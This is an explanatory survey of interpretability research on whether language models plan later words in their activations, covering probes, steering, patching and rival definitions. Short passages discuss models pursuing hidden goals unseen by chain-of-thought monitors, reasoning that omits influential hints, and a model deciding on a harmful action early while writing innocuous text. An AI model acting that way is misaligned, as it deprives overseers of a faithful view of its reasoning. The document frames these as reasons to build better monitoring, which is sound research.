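# Implicit planning in language models: how it is defined and measured

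## How a language model writes, and how its internal states are read and changed

Implicit planning, which some authors call latent planning, is planning that a language model carries out in its internal activations without writing it in its output. Language models produce text one token at a time (a token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark), and this procedure does not require a model to choose a word before reaching it. Yet the words a model writes often fit words that come later. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight Anthropic model from October 2024, and the model finished the couplet with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". "Rabbit" rhymes with "grab it" and suits the comparison begun by the words before it. The question of whether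 the model chose the later word in advance also arises on a smaller scale in ordinary grammar, as in "she is an accountant", where the article agrees with the noun after it.

A model could improvise the rabbit line, looking for a rhyme only when it reaches the last word. Or it could hold a representation of "rabbit" from the start of the line and write towards it. Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) call only the second case "planning" in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*. A strict definition requires the representation both to cause the later word and to shape the words before it. The finished line looks the same either way, so researchers have to examine what happens inside the model while it writes.

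### From text to the next token

The models in this research are transformers, a type of neural network. A transformer first splits its input into pieces called tokens. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta, splits "Colosseum" into four tokens, and other models split it differently, as Lincroft, Chan and colleagues point out in *PatchLens* (2026). The transformer then turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and refines that vector layer by layer.

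A language model's internal states can be pictured as a grid with one column for each token position and one row for each layer. The vector in a single cell is an activation. The residual stream at a position is the running vector in that column, which the layers update from bottom to top. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. Each layer reads from the stream and adds its result back, so the stream after any layer is the sum of the original token vector and everything the layers up to that point have added. Information stays in the stream unless a later layer removes it.

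At the top of the column, a fixed matrix called the unembedding, $W_U$, converts the final vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary. A standard function, the softmax, turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p = \mathrm{softmax}(W_U\, h_{\text{final}})$$

This is the next-token distribution. The software picks one token from it, appends that token to the text and runs the model again. The distribution covers only the next token, so any commitment about a word six places ahead must be represented somewhere in the grid.

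### Why an unwritten plan is possible

Each layer has two parts. The multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, works on one position at a time. Attention moves information between positions, and it does so through many small units, called heads, that run in parallel. At position $i$ a head forms a weighted sum

$$r_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, v_j$$

in which $v_j$ is a linear readout of the activation at position $j$ and the weights $A_{ij}$ add up to one. It then adds a transformed copy of $r_i$ to the residual stream at position $i$. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, measured a very clean case in Gemma-3-27B, an open-weight Google model. At the line break after the first line of a couplet, one head in layer 30 puts about 0.99 of its weight on the last word of that line. What the head adds at the line break is almost entirely information about the word that the next line has to rhyme with.

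The condition $j \le i$, which matters most for planning, lets a position read only from itself and earlier positions. An activation therefore stays the same as more text is added, and every later position can read it. This is the only mechanism a model needs to carry a plan that is not in the text. For example, if the layers compute a vector for "rabbit" at the line break, attention can read that vector while the model produces "hunger", "like" and "starving", even though "rabbit" has not yet appeared in the text.

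Attention also allows a simpler method, called late lookup, in which the model retrieves the sound of "grab it" only when the rhyme is due, without committing to a word earlier. Since the architecture allows both late lookup and early commitment, we can't tell from the architecture alone which one a given model uses.

Within the grid of layers and text positions, information travels up through the layers and forward through the text, but never down. A result that first appears in layer 40 at the line break cannot enter layer 10 at the next word. It can return to the lower layers only through a written token, which limits how many dependent steps a model can perform before writing one. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) measures this limit as the longest chain of elementary operations, such as adding two numbers,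 that a model can perform between one readable token and the next. For Google's Gemma 3 family at maximum text length, the paper's upper bounds range from 4,490 operations for the smallest model examined (1 billion parameters) to 11,662 for the largest (27 billion). The bound grows roughly in proportion to the number of layers, but only logarithmically with the length of the text. The models may use fewer operations in practice. Choosing a rhyme word probably fits well within these bounds, while a long deliberation with many dependent steps may not.

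### Written and unwritten plans

A model can also write a plan as ordinary text in its chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning it produces before its answer. In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) call planning explicit when the representations of the plan are model outputs and implicit when they are hidden activations. The same text can involve both kinds. They cite earlier experiments in which researchers biased models towards a wrong answer, and the models often wrote reasoning that justified it. The models seem to have selected the answer before they wrote the reasoning.

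Unwritten planning is of scientific interest because training rewards a model for predicting the next token, and it is not obvious that foresight should develop from that. It also matters for safety, because developers monitor models by reading their chains of thought. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) warn that a model able to plan without writing could pursue a hidden goal without alerting the monitor. Written reasoning already omits some of what influences a model. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports that, in tests of open-weight reasoning models, neither the reasoning nor the answer acknowledged a misleading hint in 11.8% of the cases where the hint influenced the model. These omissions involved hints rather than plans, but a reader of the transcript would miss an unwritten plan in the same way.

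### Tools that observe

Some tools only read a model's activations. Others change an activation and measure the effect on the output. Only the second kind can show that the model uses the information a researcher has found in its activations.

A linear probe is a small classifier that predicts some property from one activation. Ma and Rui, for example, had models complete couplets in which the first line might end in "fright" and the second in "night". They recorded the activation $h$ at the line break, trained a probe of the form $\mathrm{softmax}(Wh + b)$ on 1,000 couplets to predict the final word of the second line, and tested it on another 200. If the probe succeeds on the test couplets, the rhyme word can be decoded from the activation at the line break. However, the probe is not part of the model, and the model may not use the information that the probe picks up.

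The logit lens applies the unembedding matrix to an activation from a middle layer, which shows what the model would predict if the remaining layers were skipped. It needs no training. Lincroft and colleagues ran it on a prompt about the Eiffel Tower, and at layer 20 the activation on "Tower" ranked "France" first and "Paris" third. Later layers may overwrite a top-ranked token, however, and information that the model relies on may not show up as a token at all. The lens also tends to give noise in early layers, where the vectors are not yet in the right format for the unembedding. A newer variant, the Jacobian lens, corrects for this mismatch. It uses a thousand prompts to estimate the average effect of a small change in a layer's activation on the final layer at the same and later positions, then applies that average map to the activation before the unembedding. *Verbalizable Representations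 Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* uses this lens to examine how Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The word "spider" ranks high in the middle layers, although it occurs in neither the prompt nor the answer.

Activations usually mix many concepts, and two related tools separate them. A sparse autoencoder rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions from a dictionary of thousands. A transcoder does something similar for the computation of one MLP. It predicts the MLP's output from its input $h$ through a long intermediate list of numbers, nearly all of them zero.

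$$z = f(W_{\text{enc}}h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \text{output} \approx W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Each entry of $z$ is a feature, and ideally it responds to one concept. Researchers label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly and at the vocabulary tokens whose scores it raises, so the labels are human judgements. When Qwen-3 14B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, processes "Someone who handles financial records is", Hanna and Ameisen find features for "accountant" active on "is", before the model has written "an". Both tools read the model's internal states without changing them.

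A feature circuit is a graph of such features. Each arrow shows how much one feature directly raises another feature or the score of an output token. Lindsey and colleagues, who call these graphs attribution graphs, traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is". Features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for "capital" to promote "Austin". The graph describes a simplified replacement for the model, with attention weights copied from the original run and held fixed, so it is a hypothesis about the original model. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from their graphs on about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

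### Tools that intervene

To test the Dallas graph, Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Texas features in the original model and activated California features instead. The model then answered "Sacramento", which showed that its answer depended on the Texas step in the graph.

That test is a form of steering, which means adding a vector to an activation, or rescaling features, while the model runs. To build a steering vector, Maar and colleagues average the activations at the end of many lines that rhyme one way and subtract the average for lines that rhyme another way. They then multiply the difference by 1.5 and add it at a single token. Without steering, Gemma2 9B followed a first line ending in "wing" with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". With a vector for words ending in "-ight" added, it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". Subtracting a concept's vector instead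 of adding it suppresses that concept.

Activation patching replaces an activation with one from another run of the model, rather than with an average. Lincroft and colleagues explain it with two prompts, one about the Eiffel Tower, which the model completes with "Paris", and one about the Colosseum, which it completes with "Rome". The researcher runs both, then runs the Colosseum prompt again with one activation copied from the Eiffel Tower run. If the answer changes to "Paris", that activation held enough information to switch the city, and if the answer stays the same, the relevant information was somewhere else. A full experiment repeats the swap across layers, positions and pairs of prompts.

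Ablation removes a component, usually by setting it to zero. Hanna and Ameisen zero the "accountant" features and measure how far the probability of "an" falls. A successful ablation shows that the usual behaviour depended on the feature, unlike a successful patch, which shows that an activation can produce a behaviour in a new context.

Any intervention can also damage the model. When Nainani and colleagues suppressed a feature in a coding task, the model produced a broken fragment of a program. The later word they were tracking disappeared, but the text around it no longer made sense either, so they do not count such results as evidence of planning.

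Even a clean intervention doesn't show how its effect reached the output. A feature's direct effect is its influence on the output without passing through other features, and its total effect also includes its influence through them. In a journal citation that Lindsey and colleagues studied, Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts the year 1995 partly by adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9. Suppressing the feature for that addition has only a weak direct effect on the prediction, but it also changes the answer by weakening the features that represent the sum.

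Researchers isolate a feature's direct effect on the output by changing that feature and freezing the others at their original values. This control is important in studies of planning. A feature for "accountant" might raise the score of "an" merely because its vector resembles the output vector for "an", with no intermediate step that selects an article to suit the noun. Freezing the other features would leave this direct effect in place but remove any effect that works through them.

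## Competing definitions of planning without a written plan

Researchers can use probes, patching and steering to show that an activation contains a later word, causes it, or changes the text leading up to it. They disagree about which of these findings amount to planning, which partly explains why their conclusions differ. Maar and colleagues conclude that all 23 open-weight models they tested, the smallest with 1 billion parameters, plan implicitly. Hanna and Ameisen use a stricter definition and report that even a 14-billion-parameter model rarely plans several tokens ahead.

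The term "latent planning" also has an unrelated meaning. In *The Depth Ceiling*, Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) use it to mean discovering a multi-step strategy and carrying it out within a single forward pass (one run of the network). They test this by having models find a path through a graph. They ask how much a model can work out before it writes a token, not whether it prepares for a later word.

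### One representation with two effects

Hanna and Ameisen begin with a text of $n$ tokens that a model has to continue. The model is planning if it has an internal representation of some token or concept $t$, and if that representation has two effects:

- Forward planning: it causes the model to output $t$ at position $n+k$, where $k>1$.
- Backward planning: it causes the model to output a context that licenses $t$, which means preceding words that make $t$ fitting or likely.

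Implicit planning has two criteria, forward planning and backward planning. The next token has position $n+1$, so the condition $k>1$ places the planned word at least two tokens ahead. Without this condition, every representation that helps choose the next word would meet the forward-planning criterion, even though no words would come in between to lead up to the target.

A rhyme experiment in Jacopin (2026), *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?*, illustrates the problem. Jacopin gave the small model Gemma 2 2B a poem that broke off at "And found a hidden passage", just before a word that should rhyme with "about". He suppressed the features for "-out" words and injected a feature for "around" at each position of the prompt in turn. At the last position, this raised the probability of "around" from about 5 in 100 million to 46%, while at the other positions it had almost no effect.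 Jacopin first called the last position a "planning site", a term from earlier research on Claude 3.5 Haiku, where the effective position was the line break, several words before the rhyme. Later experiments showed that the same intervention at the line break had no effect in the small models, and in a July 2026 revision Jacopin renamed the last position a "commitment site". The intervention there had changed only the next word, so there were no earlier words in the line that the model could have adapted to the new rhyme.

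It is just as important that a single representation has both effects. Suppose a model completes "Someone who handles financial records is" with "an accountant". Two separate computations could produce that phrase, one choosing "an" from the wording of the prompt and the other choosing "accountant" from its meaning. The noun would then have played no part in the choice of article, even though the two fit together. In *(How) Do LLMs Plan in One Forward Pass?*, an earlier workshop version of their paper, Hanna and Ameisen call the definition "stringent" and say that the representation has to be causally involved in both the planned word and the context that licenses it. Removing the representation of "accountant" should therefore make the model less likely to write "an" as well as "accountant".

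Hanna and Ameisen describe planning as reasoning about which actions to take, and in which order, to achieve a goal. In their view, most earlier work on language models looked for a goal inside the model but not for any reasoning towards it.

### Four other definitions

Maar and colleagues also divide planning into a forward and a backward part, but at a different point. In their definition, a model plans forward when it forms a representation that encodes properties of a later goal token, and plans backward when it uses that representation to generate the tokens before the goal. Suppose the activation at a line break encodes the sound "-ight", but the model never uses it. This is forward planning under Maar and colleagues' definition, though unsuccessful, but not under Hanna and Ameisen's, because the activation caused nothing.

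Maar and colleagues require causation only for successful planning, in which the representation contributes causally to the goal token and the intermediate tokens make that token more likely. Plans can therefore fail. For example, a model might write "bathed in a golden" with "light" as its target and then finish with "glow". Maar and colleagues could call this an unsuccessful plan, whereas Hanna and Ameisen's first criterion excludes it because "light" never appears. Maar and colleagues also allow a less specific target, since a representation of a rhyme sound is enough even if the model has not settled on a word. This difference is smaller in practice, because Hanna and Ameisen also treat features for a rhyme sound as candidate plans when they study couplets.

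Nainani and colleagues tie their definition to the features of a sparse autoencoder. Let $y_n$ be the token that the model is about to write and $y_m$ a later one. Let $f$ be a feature at layer $l$ and an earlier position $t$, and let $W_l[f]$ be its decoding direction, the vector that the feature contributes to the activation. The feature is a *future-token encoding* of $y_m$ if $y_m$ ranks among the top $K$ tokens when the unembedding matrix converts this vector into vocabulary scores. To test for *precursor influence*, the researcher subtracts a multiple of the vector from the residual stream,

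$$h_{l,t} \;\leftarrow\; h_{l,t} - \alpha\, W_l[f], \qquad \alpha > 0,$$

and lets the model regenerate the text from position $t+1$. The feature has precursor influence on $y_m$ if three things happen:

1. The next token, $y_n$, changes.
2. At least one of the tokens between $y_n$ and $y_m$ changes.
3. The later token, $y_m$, disappears from the output.

The model is planning for $y_m$ if a single feature is a future-token encoding and also has precursor influence.

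This verdict applies to the prediction of a single token, not to a whole text. Nainani and colleagues motivate their clauses with the rabbit couplet. Suppressing the "rabbit" features changed "His hunger was like a starving rabbit" to "His hunger was a powerful habit", but left the words "His hunger was" unchanged. The features therefore pass the test when the model predicts "like" but fail it when the model predicts "His". Nainani and colleagues call it improvisation when a feature encodes a later token but influences it only at the position just before that token. They use the label "can't say" if the target already occurs in the prompt or steering produces nonsense.

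They don't present the definition as complete, and they list its assumptions. One is that a feature which ranks a token highly is related to that token. This assumption can fail when a model represents its target in another form. For example, Hanna and Ameisen gave Qwen3 models Spanish descriptions to complete with an article and a noun, such as "el pulpo" (the octopus), and the features for the planned noun responded to the English word. If such a feature also promotes only English tokens, it is not a future-token encoding of "pulpo", even if it helps the model choose "el".

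Ma and Rui work with couplets and define two properties of a location (one layer at one token position). The location contains a *planning-compatible representation* if a probe can decode the coming rhyme word from it substantially better than from other positions. It is a *causally active planning site* if replacing its activation with one from a run that targets a different rhyme substantially redirects the output towards that rhyme. Neither property concerns the words before the rhyme. The causal property also covers some cases of late lookup, where the model doesn't select a rhyme until the end of the second line. If the first line ends in "fright", the activation on "fright" encodes the word itself, so swapping it for the activation on "pain" can change the rhyme even in those cases. Ma and Rui therefore attach particular importance to the line break, which has no rhyme sound of its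 own.

The broadest definition comes from Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLM*. They take a model's activations on a prompt, $H_x$, before it has written anything, and an attribute $g(y)$ of the response $y$ that it goes on to write. The attribute might be the length of the response or the animal that appears in a story. If a probe $q$ can predict it,

$$q(H_x) \approx g(y),$$

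with more than trivial accuracy, they conclude that the model exhibits "response planning". The attribute must not be apparent from the first token of the response. Dong and colleagues leave open whether the decoded information influences what the model writes, and they name this as a main challenge for future research. One of their attributes shows how far the definition reaches. They train a probe to predict whether the model's answer to a hard question will be correct. A successful probe shows that the activations contain signs of a coming mistake, but it would be odd to say that the model planned the mistake.

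| Definition | What the activation must contain | Must it cause the later word? | What must happen to the words before it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dong and colleagues: response planning | A decodable attribute of the response | No | Nothing |
| Ma and Rui: planning-compatible representation | The rhyme word, easier to decode here than elsewhere | No | Nothing |
| Ma and Rui: causally active planning site | Information that redirects the rhyme when swapped | Yes | Nothing |
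| Nainani and colleagues: planning | A feature that promotes the later word | Yes, its removal deletes the word | The next token and at least one more must change |
| Maar and colleagues: successful planning | Properties of the goal token | Yes | They must make the goal more likely |
| Hanna and Ameisen: latent planning | The planned token or concept | Yes, at least two tokens ahead | The same representation must cause words that license the target |

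### Predictable text

Hanna and Ameisen use two imaginary models to argue that decodability is not enough to show planning. One always prints the same token, and the other prints 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. In both cases a probe could predict many later tokens, but neither task requires planning.

The model that repeats one token is an argument against decoding in general more than against Dong and colleagues, whose conditions exclude it. It has only one possible output, so a probe cannot do better than chance, and the first token reveals the whole output. It also has no planning-compatible representation in Ma and Rui's sense, because the token is equally easy to predict from every position. A small change to the counting model is a bigger problem for Dong and colleagues. If the prompts ask the model to count in twos up to various limits, the length of each response can be decoded from the prompt,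 since the limit is written there. The model could still count one step at a time and stop when it reaches the limit.

Causal tests alone don't settle the counting case. Suppose a researcher copies an activation from a run that has reached 10, 12, 14 into one that has reached 0, 2, 4. The model may then write 16 instead of 6, read that 16, and continue with 18. The swap has changed a number two steps ahead, but only through the text the model wrote in between. If we extended Ma and Rui's idea of a causally active planning site from rhymes to numbers, the site of the swap would qualify.

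Hanna and Ameisen's criteria exclude the counting case for two reasons. First, the copied activation represents 16, not the later number, 18. Second, even if the model did represent 18 at that point, the criteria would require that representation to cause the model to produce the 16 before it. A counting model produces each number from the previous one, so 18 plays no part in producing 16.

### A stored answer

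The sentence "The capital of Texas is Austin" is a harder case. A model may already represent "Austin" when it reads "Texas". Hanna and Ameisen suppose that removing this representation would stop the model from writing "Austin" two tokens later, which would satisfy the first criterion. The second criterion would also require the representation to cause the model to write "is". They consider this unlikely, because predicting "is" doesn't require knowing the capital of Texas.

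Other definitions classify the same sentence differently. Dong and colleagues would count a decodable "Austin" as planning. Maar and colleagues would count it as successful forward planning with no backward planning. Nainani and colleagues' definition also excludes it, because removing the feature leaves the next token unchanged. But it doesn't fit their description of improvisation either, because the feature affects "Austin" from an earlier position. Their detection procedure would probably still label it improvisation, putting an early stored answer in the same class as a last-minute choice.

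Some readers would call the stored answer a plan, and they have a reasonable argument. Suppose a model decides on an answer at the end of a question and then writes either "It is Austin" or "It is an elephant". The early decision could be of the same kind in both cases, but "elephant" needs an article that agrees with it, so in the second case the decision also affects the word before the answer. Under the strict definition, whether the early decision is part of a plan therefore depends on English grammar.

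Hanna and Ameisen reply that, on their view of planning, a representation of "Austin" is at most a goal, and a goal that has no effect on the steps before it guides nothing. They also note that some researchers look for representations that do not help with the next token, which is nearly the reverse of the second criterion. But the second criterion can exclude cases relevant to the safety concern that partly motivates their work. A model could decide on a harmful action early and write unremarkable text until it acted. If it would have written the same text without that decision, it would fail the second criterion, though anyone monitoring it would want to know about the decision.

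For the biased models that wrote reasoning to justify a wrong answer, Maar and colleagues treat the early selection of the answer as forward planning and the reasoning leading to it as backward planning. If one internal representation of the answer caused both, the case would meet Hanna and Ameisen's definition over a much longer stretch of text than the "an accountant" example. However, Maar and colleagues rely on experiments that drew inferences from what the models wrote and did not locate such a representation.

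### What it means to license a word

The second criterion relies on the idea that a context can "license" a word, but researchers have no agreed way to measure this. In "an accountant", the article rules out "banker" but allows "engineer", "artist" and every other noun that begins with a vowel sound. In "like a starving rabbit", grammar barely constrains the noun, and the earlier words only make an animal more likely. Hanna and Ameisen acknowledge that it is hard to quantify whether a context licenses one specific word or many.

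Maar and colleagues choose a probabilistic reading, in which the intermediate tokens must raise the likelihood of the goal. One way to write this is

$$p(t \mid c_{\text{plan}}) > p(t \mid c_{\text{other}}),$$

where $c_{\text{plan}}$ is the context that the model wrote with the target $t$ in view, and $c_{\text{other}}$ is a context written without it. The inequality doesn't settle which other context to use, how much of the earlier text the model may see, or how large the difference has to be.

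Maar and colleagues remove the first line of a couplet and the last word of the second, then have the model fill in the missing word. If the model supplies a word from the intended rhyme family more often than chance, the rest of the second line must have contained information about that family. Hanna and Ameisen keep the first line. They steer a model towards a new rhyme, then remove the last word from the line it writes and from the line it wrote without steering. The steered model completes both lines, and they count how often it produces the new rhyme.

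These tests can give different results for the same line. A line may make "-ight" words likely when it stands alone, and so pass Maar and colleagues' test. The same line might have no further effect in Hanna and Ameisen's test, because the steering has already largely fixed the rhyme. A negative result there does not rule out that the line helps prepare the rhyme.

For ordinary prose, Hanna and Ameisen judged the outputs by hand because they had found Claude's judgments unreliable for this task. They steered models towards particular words in short story fragments and examined 100 outputs per model. When they steered towards "dream", for instance, they accepted phrases such as "had a recurring dream" as adapted to the target if the unsteered text had nothing similar.

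Such judgements are difficult to make consistently. In one fragment, steering towards "night" changed "She saw a cat and started to follow it" into "She saw a cat in the night". Hanna and Ameisen wrote that "in the" seems to license "night" specifically, but it suits "garden" or "morning" equally well. When a model introduced "a small, curious fox" in another experiment, based on Dong and colleagues' story task, they judged the context too generic to suggest planning, because many animals can be small and curious. But "small, curious" probably narrows the choice of animals at least as much as "in the" narrows the choice of nouns. The two judgements may still be defensible, because "in the" creates a place for "night" that the original sentence lacked, whereas the story instructions already asked for a new animal.

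### Changed words and prepared words

Nainani and colleagues' clauses require only that the words before a target changed, which is easier to show than that those words prepared for the target. This makes the clauses simpler to apply but also easier to satisfy by accident.

A feature for cooking might raise the scores of "oven", "flour" and "recipe". Suppressing it might turn a paragraph about bread into one about travel, changing the next token and later ones and removing "oven". The feature would then pass all three clauses and also count as a future-token encoding of "oven". But the model may only have been writing about cooking, without choosing words to lead to "oven" in particular. A topic can affect a later word and the words before it without any of them preparing for another.

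Hanna and Ameisen's definition is less open to this problem because it requires a representation of a specific target and a context that licenses that target. The phrase "token or concept" makes it somewhat more open. If cooking itself can be the planned concept, a cooking feature meets the definition, because it causes both text about cooking and a context that suits it. In their experiments on articles and verbs, they limit the candidates to features that raise the score of the planned word, or the start of it, and features for which that word occurs in five of the ten most activating texts. A topic feature that strongly promotes one word could still meet these criteria.

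Their couplet experiments also showed change without preparation. Steering the 8- and 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 models towards a new rhyme made their lines depart from the original wording sooner than random sampling did. But the steered models were no more likely to reach the new rhyme after the altered lines than after the originals. The change in wording would count as evidence of planning by Nainani and colleagues' standard, but Hanna and Ameisen take the overall result as a sign that the models lack strong backward planning.

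### Whether agreement between neighbouring words is enough

The criteria may also be too loose, since they set no minimum length for the context that prepares for the target. One short word can be enough, as in Hanna and Ameisen's clearest positive cases, which are "an" before "accountant" and "is" before "1" in a sentence about how many dogs remain. Their own description of planning, as reasoning about which actions to take and in which order, suggests more than choosing one short word. The criteria also do not require a model to compare several possible targets.

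Nainani and colleagues' definition, read literally, excludes these cases. If $y_n$ is "an" and $y_{n+1}$ is "accountant", no token lies between them, so the clause about intermediate tokens cannot hold. The two strictest definitions in the table therefore classify the simplest example of planning in this research differently.

Hanna and Ameisen address a possible objection to their examples, that the "accountant" feature raises the score of "an" only directly. When they froze the other features, the remaining effect was much weaker than the full one, which suggests that the feature acts partly through other features that promote "a" or "an".

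A critic could also argue that the model treats "an accountant" as one long word spread over several tokens, so producing it takes no more planning than finishing a word. Hanna and Ameisen reply that models also choose the right verb in "there is 1 dog left", and that a model is much less likely to have stored "is 1" as a unit. This is a convincing argument against a stored phrase, but it doesn't show that the model plans any further ahead.

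They call these cases "simple planning" and do not claim to have found a general ability. They think models learn to plan for one construction at a time, starting with those that matter most for predicting the training text. A model of limited size might then learn to choose an article in advance, because articles are very common in its training data, but never learn to plan a line of verse around its rhyme.

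## Why predicting a model's later words does not show a plan

Some definitions of planning, including the one Dong and colleagues use, require only that a probe can predict something about the later text from a model's activations. Much of the early evidence for implicit planning takes this form, partly because it is cheap to collect. The inference from a successful probe to a plan has four steps:

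1. A probe predicts a property of the later text from an activation better than chance.
2. The activation reveals more about this property than the text written so far.
3. The model has computed the property, and the probe only reads it off.
4. The model uses this information to write the later text.

A high probe score establishes only the first of the four steps. Establishing all four would still meet only the first criterion, forward planning, because none of them concerns the words in between.

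### What a reader of the text could already predict

As with the model that counts up to a limit stated in its prompt, a probe may predict something that anyone could read off the text. The problem goes beyond such cases. Let $x$ be the text so far, $h$ an activation that the model computes from it, and $y$ a property of the text still to come. Since $h$ depends on nothing but $x$, it can't hold more information about $y$ than $x$ does:

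$$I(h;y) \le I(x;y)$$

Here $I$ is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The second step, read literally, is therefore always false. If the model also uses greedy decoding, which means always picking its most probable token, $x$ determines the entire continuation, and anyone with a copy of the model could predict $y$ perfectly by running it on $x$. An experiment can only show that $y$ is easier to predict from $h$ than from $x$, which would suggest that the model has already done some of the computation that leads from $x$ to $y$.

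To test this, researchers need a text-only baseline, a second predictor that learns from the same examples and labels but receives the text instead of the activation. Such a baseline can account for nearly all of a probe's success. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) tests whether activations can predict whether a model's answer will be correct. The models' accuracy ranged from about 62% in the easiest category of questions to 20% in the hardest, so the category alone was a good predictor. Activations improved on the best prompt-based predictor by at most about three percentage points, which was within the noise.

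In other tasks, probes on a model's activations do predict better than classifiers that see only the text. In *Structured but Silent* (2026), probes predict which capabilities a user's request calls for. On 220 requests with misleading wording, they got all three labels right 60% of the time, against 36% to 39% for three text classifiers. However, a probe that beats text-based predictors may not beat other baselines. *Confidence Without Cause* (2026) uses a probe to predict how sensitive a model is to shortcuts in physics questions. The probe beat every text-based predictor but was statistically indistinguishable from a simple measure of the model's uncertainty.

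### How much the probe works out for itself

A probe learns from examples, so it may compute a property itself when it seems to read that property from the model. For example, an activation might encode a forest, night-time and a flying animal. A powerful probe could learn that stories with these ingredients usually contain an owl, and predict one even if the model does not yet represent it.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this risk. They studied probes that predict a word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For comparison they built a control task, in which every word in the vocabulary received a random tag and kept it wherever it occurred. A probe can learn these tags only by memorising which word has which. The gap between the two scores is the probe's selectivity:

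$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on real tags} - \text{accuracy on random tags}$$

A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% on the real tags and 92.8% on the random ones. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real tags but only 71.2% on the random ones, so the larger probe's extra capacity mostly helped it memorise. When Hewitt and Liang cut the hidden layer to 10 units, accuracy on the random tags fell to 80.6%, with almost no loss on the real ones.

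Control tasks also have weaknesses. They give each word one fixed random tag, whereas in real sentences a word like "love" can be a noun or a verb. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that this makes the control task unlike natural language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that accuracy on random tags dropped substantially when the probes used representations from a model with random weights. Accuracy on the control task therefore depends on the representation as well as the probe.

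Probes for later text can also succeed by detecting how far along the text is. A probe for the number of remaining tokens might only detect that the conclusion has begun. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) deals with a similar problem by shuffling the labels among activations from the same position, so that position predicts the shuffled labels as well as the real ones. Probes for the real labels still scored higher, by an average of 0.28 in Llama 3.1 8B, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

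Few studies of planning have applied controls like these. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) warns that a powerful probe can fit a mapping that the language model does not implement. Its probes for upcoming tokens clearly beat random guessing only for the next token.

### Decodable but unused

Information can be present in an activation without affecting what the model writes, because later layers respond only to some directions in the residual stream. A vector for "financial records" might overlap with one for "accountant" merely because the words occur in the same texts. A probe could then predict "accountant" from an activation that has no effect on whether the model writes that word.

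*A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) credits Ravichander and colleagues (2021) and Elazar and colleagues (2021) with asking whether successful probing implies that a model uses the information the probe finds. Hanna and Ameisen cite the Ravichander study as evidence that it does not. Only an intervention can show whether the model uses the information, however good the probe or the baseline.

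### Later tokens and later paragraphs

*Future Lens* (Pal, Sun and colleagues, 2023) measures how much information a single activation contains about the next few tokens in GPT-J-6B, an open-weight model with 28 layers. For example, the model continues "Madison Square Garden is located in" with "New York City", and the paper tests whether "York" can be predicted from the activation on "in", two tokens earlier.

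Linear probes on a middle layer correctly predicted the second token ahead in roughly a quarter of cases. The best method copied the activation into a run of the same model on an artificial prompt of ten vectors, which Pal and colleagues had trained to draw out later tokens. It was right about 48% of the time, compared with 20.1% for a baseline built from counts of adjacent tokens. Its accuracy was highest in the middle layers, whereas accuracy for the next token was highest in the last layer.

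The activation clearly holds information beyond the next token, but several features of the experiment make this weaker evidence of foresight. Pal and colleagues tested only positions where the model had predicted the next token correctly, which favours predictable text. Accuracy rose from 26% where the model was least confident about the next token to 95% where it was most confident, so the method worked best when the continuation was nearly fixed. The baseline used only token pairs, while the activation drew on an average of more than 500 tokens of context. The best method also supplied the tokens in between, so it predicted "York" with "New" already in place, and it could use all the layers above the transplant to compute the answer. Pal and colleagues do not call their finding planning, and they list the need for other baselines as a limitation.

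Pochinkov, Benoit and colleagues (2024), in *Extracting Paragraphs from LLM Token Activations*, studied topics rather than individual tokens. They asked Gemma 2 9B to write about one topic and then another, and saved the activations on the blank line between the two paragraphs. They then inserted these activations, at all layers, into a run whose prompt contained only a blank line. The text the model then generated closely resembled the original second paragraph, with an average distance of 0.214, compared with 0.973 for unrelated text.

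Because this is an intervention, it shows that the activations can cause the model to write about a topic. But the swap included the final layer, so it also supplied the next token. Pochinkov and colleagues therefore gave the blank-line run the opening words of the original paragraph instead. One word reduced the distance to 0.616 and two reduced it to 0.303, so two words provided most of the information that the activations did. The prompt had also named both topics, so the model only had to retrieve the second one. In informal trials with more complicated topics, the activations reproduced only part of the content. One set of activations from a paragraph on recent findings in astrophysics produced a text about recent advances in artificial intelligence.

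In *ParaScopes*, Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues (2025) define planning at a given scale as the presence of decodable information about text at that scale. They acknowledge that a complex probe may indicate plans that are not there. In Llama 3.2 3B, they used a linear map to predict a summary vector of the next paragraph from the activations on a blank line. Texts generated from the predicted vectors had a similarity of 0.55 to the real paragraph, compared with 0.50 for texts generated from its first five tokens and 0.20 for texts generated without any context.

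Neither baseline included the earlier text, which the activations depended on. When the model wrote the paragraph from the full preceding text, the similarity was 0.82, so the text predicted the paragraph much better than the activation did. A separate experiment with Gemma 2 9B also suggests that the model represents upcoming text only a short way ahead. When the text changed topic from blockchain to Mayan architecture, the new topic was barely detectable before the blank line between them and became prominent at that line. Pochinkov and colleagues describe the model as relatively myopic.

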